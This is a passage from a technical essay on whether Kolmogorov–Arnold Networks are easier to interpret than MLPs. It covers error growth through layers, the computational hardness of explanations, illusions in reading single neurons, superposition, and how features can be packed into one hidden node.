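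Defining a symbol for each hidden node, such as u = sin(πx) + y², avoids the repetition, and the description then needs only as many terms as there are edges. But someone still has to work out what each symbol means, as with the unnamed axes of plots in deeper layers. An MLP of the same shape has the same number of paths, so a KAN is easier to follow only to the extent that it is smaller or its hidden nodes are easier to interpret.

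### How a misreading grows

People make small errors when they read a curve from a plot or replace it with a formula. In a one-layer KAN, an error of 0.1 in one curve causes an error of 0.1 in the output. In a deeper network, later curves enlarge or shrink that error.

Suppose a reader of the running example takes the sine curve to be 0.1 higher than it is. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the reader calculates a hidden value of 2.1 instead of 2 and predicts an output of e^2.1, or 8.17, instead of 7.39, so the error grows from 0.1 to 0.78. At x = −0.5 and y = 0, the hidden value is −1, and the same misreading changes the predicted output from 0.368 to 0.407, an error of only 0.039. The errors differ because the exponential is about twenty times as steep at the first point.

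Along any one path, a small error is multiplied by the slope of each later curve. Four later curves with a slope of 3 multiply an error by 81, and four with a slope of ½ divide it by 16. When an early node feeds many later ones, the errors along all the paths add up, and those with opposite signs can partly cancel. Errors in different curves add up in the same way. If a reader misjudges each of the 384 curves entering a node by 0.01, the node's value is off by 3.84 when all the errors have the same sign, and typically by about 0.2 when their signs are random.

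Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning in their main theorem on accuracy. They replace the exact smooth curves of a KAN with splines, one layer at a time, and add up the resulting output errors. With cubic splines the total is at most C/G⁴, where G is the grid size, so doubling the grid size divides this limit by 16. The constant C depends on the function and on how the network represents it, and must account for the slopes of the later layers. Liu and colleagues leave open how C grows with the number of inputs. The theorem therefore implies that finer grids help, but not that a given error in an early curve is harmless.

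*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects formula extraction. It compares the usual method, which fits a named function to each edge separately, with one that tries each of 25 candidate functions inside the network, briefly retrains the whole network with each, and keeps the candidate with the lowest final error. The test networks had one hidden layer and learned ten formulas from physics, with various settings for width, pruning and regularization.

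On four of the ten formulas, the in-context method with ordinary spline curves had the lowest median error, between 63.0% and 99.8% below that of the usual method. In the most extreme case, the median squared error fell from 0.0992 to 0.000248. On three more formulas, an in-context method had the lowest error when the original network used a different type of curve. On the remaining three, separate fitting did best when the network used that other type of curve, so judging edges one by one is not always a mistake.

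Part of the improvement must come from the retraining, which lets the other edges adapt to each choice, so the final formula can predict well without closely describing the original network. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 100 training steps per candidate, it needs 2,500 steps for each edge, or about 369 million for a single layer of 147,456 edges.

### Finding the lowest output

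Some useful questions concern the whole network. For example, an engineer who has trained a KAN to predict the cost of running a plant may want the settings with the lowest predicted cost and a guarantee that no others are better. With a one-layer KAN, the engineer can get both from the plots by taking the setting at the lowest point of each curve. This doesn't work with hidden nodes, because the nodes share inputs and settings that suit one node may be bad for another.

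In *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, Karia, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) measured how long it takes to find such a guaranteed minimum. They trained 86 KANs with two to ten inputs on two standard test functions and gave each to a general-purpose solver on a laptop, with a two-hour limit. The solver has to determine which polynomial piece of each curve applies, and it rules out regions of inputs until its best solution matches a proven lower bound.

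The solver finished a third to almost half of the networks within ten minutes, depending on how Karia and colleagues set up the problem. Given two hours, it finished only about 60%. The following times are for networks with one hidden layer.

| Hidden nodes | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 s | 36 s | 44 s |
| 3 | 121 s | 151 s | over 2 hours |
| 4 | 207 s | 3,459 s | over 2 hours |
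| 5 | 391 s | 5,038 s | over 2 hours |
| 6 | 1,292 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| 8 | 3,355 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

A [5,3,1] network has 18 edge functions. A person could look at all of them in three minutes, but two hours of computation did not establish the network's lowest output.

More intricate curves also slowed the solver, though less than extra nodes did. With two inputs and two hidden nodes, raising the grid size from 3 to 27 increased the time from 5 to 210 seconds. Depth had an irregular effect. One network with three inputs and five hidden layers took 288 seconds, while ones with three and four hidden layers ran out of time. The number of inputs had the clearest effect. Under the basic setup, the solver finished 22 of 23 networks with two inputs but only 3 of 19 with ten.

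MLPs did not always do better. On the two-input test function, whose true minimum is −6.551, a KAN with seven hidden nodes gave exactly that value after 1,138 seconds. An MLP with one layer of 64 neurons took 2 seconds but gave −2.844, because it had learned the function badly. Two such layers gave −6.293 in 604 seconds, and with three the solver ran out of time. Karia and colleagues recommend KANs for fewer than five inputs and MLPs for more than five, because the effort for MLPs rises less steeply as inputs are added. They did not tune the training of either kind of network, so the comparison could change.

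### Which questions are provably hard

A cleverer solver might be much faster. Complexity theorists study whether any method could answer a type of question quickly in every case. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the effort grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. They show that a question is hard by proving that a quick method for it would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which no quick method is known. The results below rule out quick methods only if P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

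*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) applies this approach to additive models. One type it covers adds up spline curves, which makes it essentially a one-layer KAN. Suppose a model of this type approves a loan if the total score is at least zero. An applicant's income contributes 5 points, savings 2 and debts −1, for a total of 6. The curves' lowest values are −1, −2 and −2, respectively. If income stays the same, the total can't fall below 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so income alone guarantees approval. Savings alone do not, because the total could fall to 2 − 1 − 2 = −1.

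A set of inputs that guarantees the decision in this way is called a sufficient reason. For spline models, a computer can find the smallest one in polynomial time by ranking the inputs by how far each could lower the total. The ranking requires the lowest and highest points of each curve, which are easy to find for a spline. If each component is a neural network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is hard for continuous inputs. This advantage of readable edge functions has been proven only for a single layer.

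Other questions are hard to answer even for the spline model. One is what share of all possible values for the remaining inputs would leave the decision unchanged. Another is the Shapley value of an input, which is its average contribution over all orders in which one could add the inputs. Shapley values are easy to compute when the model outputs the score itself, because the contributions add, but hard when it outputs only yes or no. In a KAN, the yes-or-no threshold is a further edge function shaped like a step, applied to the score, which becomes a hidden node. The hardness therefore appears with the first composition. Rounding the model's numbers and allowing only a few values for each input makes both questions tractable.

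*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several simple models vote. Even two linear models are enough to make some questions about an ensemble hard to answer. Suppose three on-off inputs determine which of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 are added together. One linear model votes yes if the total is at least 11, and another votes yes if it is at most 11. Both vote yes only when the total is exactly 11, as with 3 + 8. Each model is easy to understand, but finding an input for which both vote yes means solving the subset sum problem, which has no known quick method when there are many long numbers.

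| Question about a yes-or-no decision | Additive spline model, continuous inputs | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee it? | polynomial time | coNP-complete with two models |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | polynomial time | Σ₂ᴾ-complete with five models |
| What is the smallest set whose change could reverse it? | polynomial time | NP-complete with two models |
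| What share of the other inputs' values preserves it? | #P-complete | #P-complete with one model |
| What is an input's Shapley value? | #P-complete | #P-hard with one model |

(The names in the table are classes of hard problems. NP and coNP concern yes-or-no questions, Σ₂ᴾ contains both and is probably larger, and #P concerns counting. The results on Shapley values assume that the inputs are statistically independent.)

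The questions stay hard even if every voting model has a fixed, small size. Using fewer models helps if they are decision trees, since four of the five questions can be answered in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason. The difficulty therefore comes from how the models combine, even when each one is simple.

Neither study is about KANs, but the ensemble result also applies to them in the worst case. Straight-line edges can compute the linear totals, steep edges can turn them into votes, and a further layer can count the votes. Explaining KANs with three layers and arbitrarily steep edges is therefore at least as hard in the worst case as explaining these ensembles. All five questions are also hard to answer for a single ReLU network, so a deep KAN has no worst-case advantage over an MLP.

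These results measure the computation required, not human understanding. A sufficient reason with two inputs may be easy to understand even if a computer takes a week to find it. People may also understand a network well enough for their purposes without the smallest sufficient reason.

### Typical networks and worst cases

A hardness proof only requires that some networks be difficult, and those networks may encode puzzles that no real dataset resembles. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, whose worst-case functions are useless in practice. They write that physicists care more about "typical cases rather than worst cases", and that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and combine only a few things at a time. By the same argument, if a trained network has few strong interactions, a reader may be able to ignore most of the paths when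 explaining it.

Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) offer good evidence for this in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*. Their model is in effect a two-layer KAN built one hidden node at a time. After training it, they split its output exactly into the effects of single inputs, the additional effects of pairs, and a remainder from three or more inputs.

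The effect of x alone is the average output at each value of x, taken over the values of all other inputs, minus the overall average. If x and y both average zero, the function xy has no single-input effects, because averaging over y gives zero for every x. The function x² + y² has only single-input effects. Unlike the mixed derivative, these effects depend on the data. If y averages 2 instead, the effect of x alone in xy is 2x. For each hidden node, the calculation needs only one-dimensional averages, because every input reaches the node through a single curve. This shortcut does not extend directly to deeper KANs, where an input can reach the same node along many paths.

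On 35 prediction tasks with real or simulated data and between 5 and 116 inputs, the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variation in the model's output. For house prices around Seattle, the figure was 99.4%. Readers could see that enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet added about $300,000 to the predicted price at one latitude and $268,000 at another. Using only these single and pairwise effects raised the typical error from $100,200 to $104,100. A readable summary of the network is therefore possible here, but it consists of derived curves and surfaces rather than the original edge functions.

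But dropping the small remainder sometimes increases the error greatly. When Cheon and colleagues dropped it, the error rose by a median of 4.1% across the tasks, but by 252% to 1,981% on four of them. Such large increases can happen because a very accurate model has little error to begin with. If the remainder holds 1% of the variation, dropping it causes an error of about 10% of the output's typical spread, which is ten times the error of a model accurate to 1%. On a task about aircraft wing noise, single inputs and pairs accounted for 84% of the variation, and leaving out the rest raised the error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels.

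All of these tasks use tabular data. The 99.2% figure may not hold for language or images, which may require many more inputs to interact because the meaning of a word or pixel depends heavily on its surroundings.

Even when the data have a simple structure, some questions about a KAN still take a lot of computation to answer. One of Karia and colleagues' test functions has interactions only between neighbouring inputs, x₁ with x₂, x₂ with x₃, and so on. A KAN with five inputs and five hidden nodes learned it very accurately. After two hours, the solver had narrowed the network's lowest output to between 0.19 and 0.27, close to the true function's minimum of 0, but had not found the exact value.

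## Readable neurons in multilayer perceptrons

Long before KANs existed, researchers found single neurons in MLPs that each seemed to respond to one thing, such as curves or dog heads, even though nobody could explain the networks as a whole. Their experience is a useful guide to what readable edge functions might achieve in a large KAN.

Most of their studies used convolutional networks, which process images, or transformers, which process text. Both contain the same kind of neuron as a plain MLP. A convolutional network applies each neuron at every position in the image. A transformer alternates MLP layers with attention layers, which move information between words.

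### Guessing what a neuron responds to

The usual way to read a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and look for what the ones that activate it most have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221 in the final layer, each of three text sources would have supported a confident but different label. The top questions from Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

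Bolukbasi and colleagues then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets held a neuron's top sentences and which were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. This seems to be because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region, so a neuron's top sentences are often neighbours that resemble one another, whatever the neuron represents.

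Random mixtures of neurons produced the same illusion, with patterns in 82% of the sets. This suggests that the study is stronger evidence against the method than against MLP neurons. The "neurons" it examined are the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence, which have no activation functions of their own. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting a particular next word probably behave more consistently. Its top examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text, though it concedes that the illusion could still occur.

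Some meanings in BERT were consistent across collections. For 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common within a single collection as the neuron's value rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four collections.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people can read neurons without asking them to label the neurons. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that did not, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 responses for 767 neurons in nine networks. With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

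None of the networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters. The others included one with 89 million parameters and some trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. Two of the newest designs scored slightly worse than GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. All the networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the study does not show how current ones would do.

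The 80% figure applies only to the images with the most extreme values. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, scores dropped sharply. People had learned what excites a neuron most but could predict much less of its ordinary behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even this limited test would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 neurons in GoogLeNet.

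### Whether the readable neurons do the work

A correct label would still not show that a neuron matters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ_max is the neuron's average value for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on aeroplanes and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time by setting their output to zero, and measured how much worse the network performed.

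In an MLP trained on handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity barely predicted how much damage deleting it did (rank correlation 0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Most of this effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, deleting highly selective neurons did no more harm than deleting unselective ones.

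Class selectivity is only a rough measure of readability. A neuron that detects curves may respond equally to cups and wheels, so a person can understand it even though it favours no class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features such as curves. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions a study in which deleting neurons tuned to the orientation of lines did more harm than deleting less tuned ones.

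Deleting one neuron at a time can also miss redundancy between neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that deleting two neurons together often does more damage than the two separate deletions combined. Overall accuracy can also hide the effects of deletion. In one experiment in *Selectivity considered harmful*, deleting selective neurons made a network worse at particular classes, though not always the ones those neurons were selective for, and gains on other classes often offset the loss.

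To avoid these problems, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that class selectivity was unnecessary and in some cases made the networks worse. The original result has also held up in a later network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that deleting selective neurons from a fully trained 50-layer network did less harm than deleting random ones. An explanation of an image classifier based on its most class-selective neurons may therefore leave out much of what makes the classifier work.

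### Why many neurons have no single meaning

The earlier example of three features sharing two nodes was constructed by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce similar arrangements. Their network compresses a list of features x into a few hidden numbers and then tries to recover the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

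Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance with two hidden numbers. When the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important ones, each with its own direction. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

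As in the earlier example, the ReLU removes the negative reading when only one feature of a pair is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. If the features are independent and each is present 20% of the time, they can cancel in only 4% of cases.

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also gives its two neighbours a reading of about 0.31. The ReLU alone does not remove these false readings. But if every direction has length 1.2 instead of 1 and the constant b is −0.45, the correct reading is still about 1 and the others are zero. The readings are wrong again when two features occur together or one occurs at partial strength.

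Elhage and colleagues think two opposing pressures determine whether neurons in real networks have clear meanings. Activation functions act on each neuron separately, which tends to align features with individual neurons. Having many rare features tends to make them share neurons instead. This would explain why neurons with clear meanings are fairly common in some image networks and apparently rare in language models. They caution that it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks.

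Later toy-model studies show that superposition is a matter of degree. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varies the amount by adjusting weight decay, a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all features as equally important and describes an intermediate state in which some features overlap and the network drops others.

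### A design that made more neurons readable

If architecture affects how features line up with neurons, a better architecture might make more neurons readable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested this idea with SoLU, the activation function in which neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If four neurons have the values (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU leaves them almost unchanged, but it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that uses a single neuron therefore stays strong, while one spread over many neurons shrinks.

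The team judged 600 neurons from language models of five sizes, half of them from models with SoLU, without knowing which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team does not know why the benefit shrank, but suggests that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

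On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after it restored the performance. This step subtracts the layer's average and divides by its spread, so multiplying all the values by the same number makes no difference. SoLU's denominator is the same for every neuron, so it cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))=\mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The denominator changes the values a researcher sees but not what the layer passes on. The remaining function, x·eˣ, still amplifies large values more than small ones. But when every value is small, normalisation enlarges them, so the layer can still pass on features spread over many neurons.

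One member of the team checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand text examples and found many more unrelated ones after normalisation than before, especially where the neuron responded weakly. The team considered the effect striking, but the check was informal and he knew which examples came from before normalisation and which from after. They warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU values could miss these features and wrongly believe they had understood them all.

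The team later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest examples only show whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active. They no longer think the measure is a good guide for designing networks whose neurons have single meanings.

The clearest success was in a model with one layer. Apart from normalisation, each neuron in such a model adds a fixed multiple of its value to the score of each possible next piece of text. One neuron responded to base64, a way of writing data as jumbled letters and digits. As expected, it made jumbled fragments more likely and English words less likely. Researchers could check the label against the neuron's effect and obtain a complete rule from input to output. In deeper models, later layers can change that effect, as they can in a KAN.

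Elhage and colleagues also argued that even if every neuron in a large model were readable, labelling all the millions of neurons "would not make the 'global picture' interpretable by humans" without some further structure or summary.

### Larger units and smaller circuits

Some researchers respond to unreadable neurons by looking for units that are easier to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and describes each state of a layer using only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that such a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next can then involve too much of the network to be manageable.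 A transcoder is a wider layer that imitates the original MLP layer but has few units active at a time.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons work better than many researchers had thought. They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parents are". They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. They scored the result as

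$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where m is how far the correct verb's score exceeds the wrong one's, and "nothing" means that all the neurons have their average values. If the lead is 4 points in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. With about 200 neurons it was almost 1. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

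Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. They also avoided some known faults of those features, which reproduce the original model imperfectly and can each respond to several things. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' values.

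This is good evidence that people can explain and control particular behaviours of a large network. But the 200 neurons cover only the choice of verb form in four simple sentence patterns. A full account of the model would need circuits for everything else it does, and an explanation of how the circuits share neurons.

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to understand networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued this goal by breaking networks into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has turned more to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

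Some newer tools skip individual units. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that applies a single linear map to a layer's activity to identify the concepts the model is using. Such a tool can reveal an intermediate step in the model's reasoning without explaining how the neurons produced it.

These changes of direction are only weak evidence that complete explanations are out of reach, because Lindsey's reasons are practical. They include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

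### A chip with every part known

Neuron labels may fail because they are uncertain, a problem that edge functions, which are exact, don't have. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system whose parts are also known exactly, the MOS 6502 chip, which ran early computers and games consoles. Their simulation included all 3,510 of the chip's main transistors and all the connections between them, and they could record any part at any moment. They applied standard methods from neuroscience while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

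The researchers first disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and another 186 were each necessary for only one game. These 186 perform simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need and the others did not, so calling any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

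They also looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some depended on it strongly, although they had no direct role in setting brightness. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns. Some followed real signals, such as the chip's clock, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Engineers understand this chip by describing it in levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic on stored numbers. Jonas and Kording think they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They lacked the right concepts for groups of parts, and they would not have gained those concepts from more data on single transistors.

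### What carries over to edge functions

A neuron's label, such as "French text", is a guess about which inputs give the neuron a high value, whereas an edge function's plot shows exactly what one connection does to the number it receives. The closest equivalent of the plot in an MLP is a connection's weight, which is also exact but shows much less. KANs do not come with descriptions of what their hidden nodes stand for, which would be the closest equivalent of neuron labels.

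Some failures of neuron reading therefore can't happen to edge functions, and on these the sceptic's comparison with neurons is unfair to KANs. A trained edge function is the same curve whether the input text comes from Quora, Wikipedia or novels, though each source may use a different part of it. The participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study could mainly predict extreme responses, but anyone can read a first-layer plot at ordinary values too.

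The comparison with neurons is much fairer for hidden nodes. To name a hidden node, a reader would probably collect the inputs that give it the highest values, as researchers do with neurons, and could fall for the same illusion. The reader can also inspect the curves that feed the node, but if there are a thousand, this may help little more than inspecting a neuron's thousand weights. If a node represents several features at once, no single name will describe it accurately.

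The deletion studies justify caution about picking out familiar curves. A sine is easier to recognise than an irregular wiggle, but it is not necessarily more important to the output. A curve that looks nearly flat can also matter, because steep later curves can amplify a weak signal, much as normalisation does in the SoLU models.

The microprocessor is in some ways closer to a KAN than the neuron is, because people know exactly what each transistor does. However, the chip's transistors are all of one type, so nearly everything specific to the chip is in its wiring. An unpruned KAN connects every node to every node in the next layer, so everything specific to it is in its curves. A reader therefore learns more about a KAN from a full set of plots than about a chip from a list of its transistors. But the chip's designers built it from adders and registers, and a trained KAN may not contain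 any such groups.

The comparison with MLPs is weakest for small scientific KANs. Nearly all the evidence about neurons comes from networks that process images or text and have thousands or millions of neurons. The knot network has one hidden node and 17 inputs with known meanings, so the problems with interpreting BERT's neurons give little reason to doubt an interpretation of this network. A KAN with thousands of hidden nodes would be hard to understand for most of the same reasons as an MLP of that size.

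## Whether a hidden node carries several features at once

Every edge function that leaves a hidden node receives the same number, the node's sum. To pass on two features of the input, a node must encode both in this number, and later edge functions must be able to separate them.

A node can depend on many inputs and still have a single meaning. Liu and colleagues give the example exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)), which a [4,2,1,1] KAN can compute with smooth curves. One node in its first hidden layer holds x₁² + x₂², the squared distance of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin. Later edges cannot recover x₁ or x₂ from this node, but the rest of the computation uses only the squared distance. A node is harder to interpret when it carries several features that later edges can separate.

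### Packing two digits into one node

Suppose x and y are digits from 0 to 9 and a hidden node holds s = x + 10y. Both incoming edge functions are straight lines. If x = 3 and y = 2, the node's value is 23. Each of the 100 pairs of digits gives a different value of s, so both digits can be recovered from the node's value.

One outgoing edge can recover x with a sawtooth curve, which climbs from 0 to 9 ten times and drops back to 0 after each climb but the last. Another can recover y with a staircase. An edge can even compute any function of the two digits directly, since its curve only needs the right height at 100 points.

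| The outgoing curve gives | s = 23 (x = 3, y = 2) | s = 29 (x = 9, y = 2) | s = 30 (x = 0, y = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| xy | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| x² + y² | 13 | 85 | 9 |

A [2,1,1] KAN can therefore multiply two digits with two straight lines and one jagged curve. The jagged curve has ten ramps, one for each value of y, with slopes from 0 to 9. It is the multiplication table with its rows laid end to end. A reader can plot the whole network and look up any product, but learns no more about multiplication than from the table. For an arbitrary function of two digits, the jagged curve would pass through 100 unrelated heights.

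If the digits run from 1 to 9, another [2,1,1] KAN can compute the same products with two logarithms and an exponential. Its hidden node holds the logarithm of the product, and its three curves show a method that also works for numbers outside the table. The two networks have the same shape and the same outputs, so a reader can't tell from a KAN's size alone whether its plots will make it understandable.

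Packing also makes nodes harder to name. A researcher who collected the inputs with the highest values of s would find only pairs with y = 9, and might conclude that the node detects large y. This method suits ReLU networks better, because a neuron's highest values are the ones it passes on most strongly. A KAN's outgoing curve can peak at s = 42 and be zero everywhere else, so an important feature may lie in the middle of a node's range.

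### What limits packing

There seem to be no experiments on how many features a hidden node in a trained KAN carries at once. The limits below follow from the architecture and arithmetic.

One limit is the grid size, because a cubic spline with G intervals can change direction at most G + 1 times. The sawtooth changes direction 18 times, so it needs a grid size of at least 17. A grid size of 5 allows only six changes. An arbitrary table of 100 heights needs about 100 coefficients, or a grid size of about 97.

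Recovering y roughly is much easier, because the straight line (s − 4.5)/10 is always within 0.45 of y. The error depends on x, so x interferes with the estimate of y, much as features in superposition interfere with one another. A coarse edge function can therefore approximate the largest component of a packed value, but not the finer ones.

Noise also limits how many features a node can hold. If s changes from 29 to 30, the recovered x changes from 9 to 0. The curve that carries y into the node spans 90 units, so an error of about 1% of its range is enough to cause this mistake. A third digit would make the tolerance about ten times smaller. In general, a node needs 10^k distinguishable values to hold k digits and 2^k to hold k on-off features. Twenty on-off features require more than a million values, and an outgoing curve that could give each value any output would need a comparably fine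 grid.

Packing features into one node takes far fewer distinct values when the features are rare. Suppose at most one of 100 on-off features is present at a time. The node can take the value 0 for no feature, 1 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2, and so on, so it needs only 101 values. A curve with a narrow bump at 7 detects feature 7. But if features 3 and 4 occur together, their contributions also add up to 7, and the network responds as if feature 7 were present.

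Training may rarely find codes like these, even where the grid allows them. Liu and colleagues initialize every spline close to zero, and a jagged curve is useful only once its jumps line up with the right values of s. If a smooth solution exists, training can presumably reach it more easily.

These limits apply to packing features within one node. Features can also share many nodes as overlapping directions, as in the pentagon found in MLPs. The incoming edges can then be straight lines, so a small grid does not prevent this. The KAN layers audited in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* have grid size 2, which is much too coarse for the sawtooth, but they are 384 nodes wide, enough for many overlapping directions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) estimates that a layer of width d can store and compute with roughly d² features, or about 147,000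 for 384 nodes, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. This estimate is theoretical, and nobody has counted that many features in a KAN.

### Flexible edges and fixed activations

Anything an MLP neuron can represent, a KAN node can represent too. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) proves that every MLP with one hidden layer is a special case of a KAN. The proof uses straight lines as incoming edge functions and copies of the MLP's activation function as outgoing ones:

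$$\psi_{kj}(x_j)=w_{kj}x_j+\beta_{kj},\qquad \phi_k(s)=c_k\,\sigma(s)$$

The constants β add up to the neuron's constant, so node k holds exactly the total that enters neuron k. If neuron k mixes French text with chemical formulas, so does the node. Spline edges may only approximate σ, but this doesn't change the node's value. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a consequence of what an architecture permits, and by that standard KANs permit it.

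They may even make it easier, because a KAN needs fewer parts to unpack a value. A single ReLU neuron that receives only s either never falls or never rises as s grows, so it can pick out the highest or lowest values but not s = 42. An MLP needs three such neurons to make a narrow bump there:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-41)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-42)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-43)$$

This is 1 at s = 42 and 0 at every other whole number. The sawtooth takes 19 ReLU neurons, one for the first rise and one for each of the 18 corners. With a fine enough grid, a KAN can compute either function on a single edge.

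Edge functions could also help with features that share many nodes. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* suggests that networks may be more expressive if they tolerate small errors in stored features, and proposes reading such features with a function that removes only small errors. A KAN edge could learn such a function, which would be flat near zero and rise beyond that range.

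A KAN may have less to store than an MLP, because it can put a whole sine wave on one edge and use its nodes for other things. But Liu and colleagues say KANs usually need far fewer nodes per layer than MLPs, so each node may have to carry more features. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem as an extreme case

The theorem that inspired KANs shows how far packing can go. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that for any number n ≥ 2 of inputs between 0 and 1, there are continuous inner functions φ with which one can write every continuous function f as

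$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=0}^{2n}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

This is a KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1], with 2n+1 hidden sums. For two inputs, it has five hidden sums, ten inner functions and five outer functions. The inner functions depend only on n, so only the outer functions change with the task, as Polson and Sokolov pointed out. With 17 inputs, a network that predicts knot signatures and one that predicts house prices could have the same 595 first-layer plots, and each of their 35 hidden sums would mix all 17 inputs.

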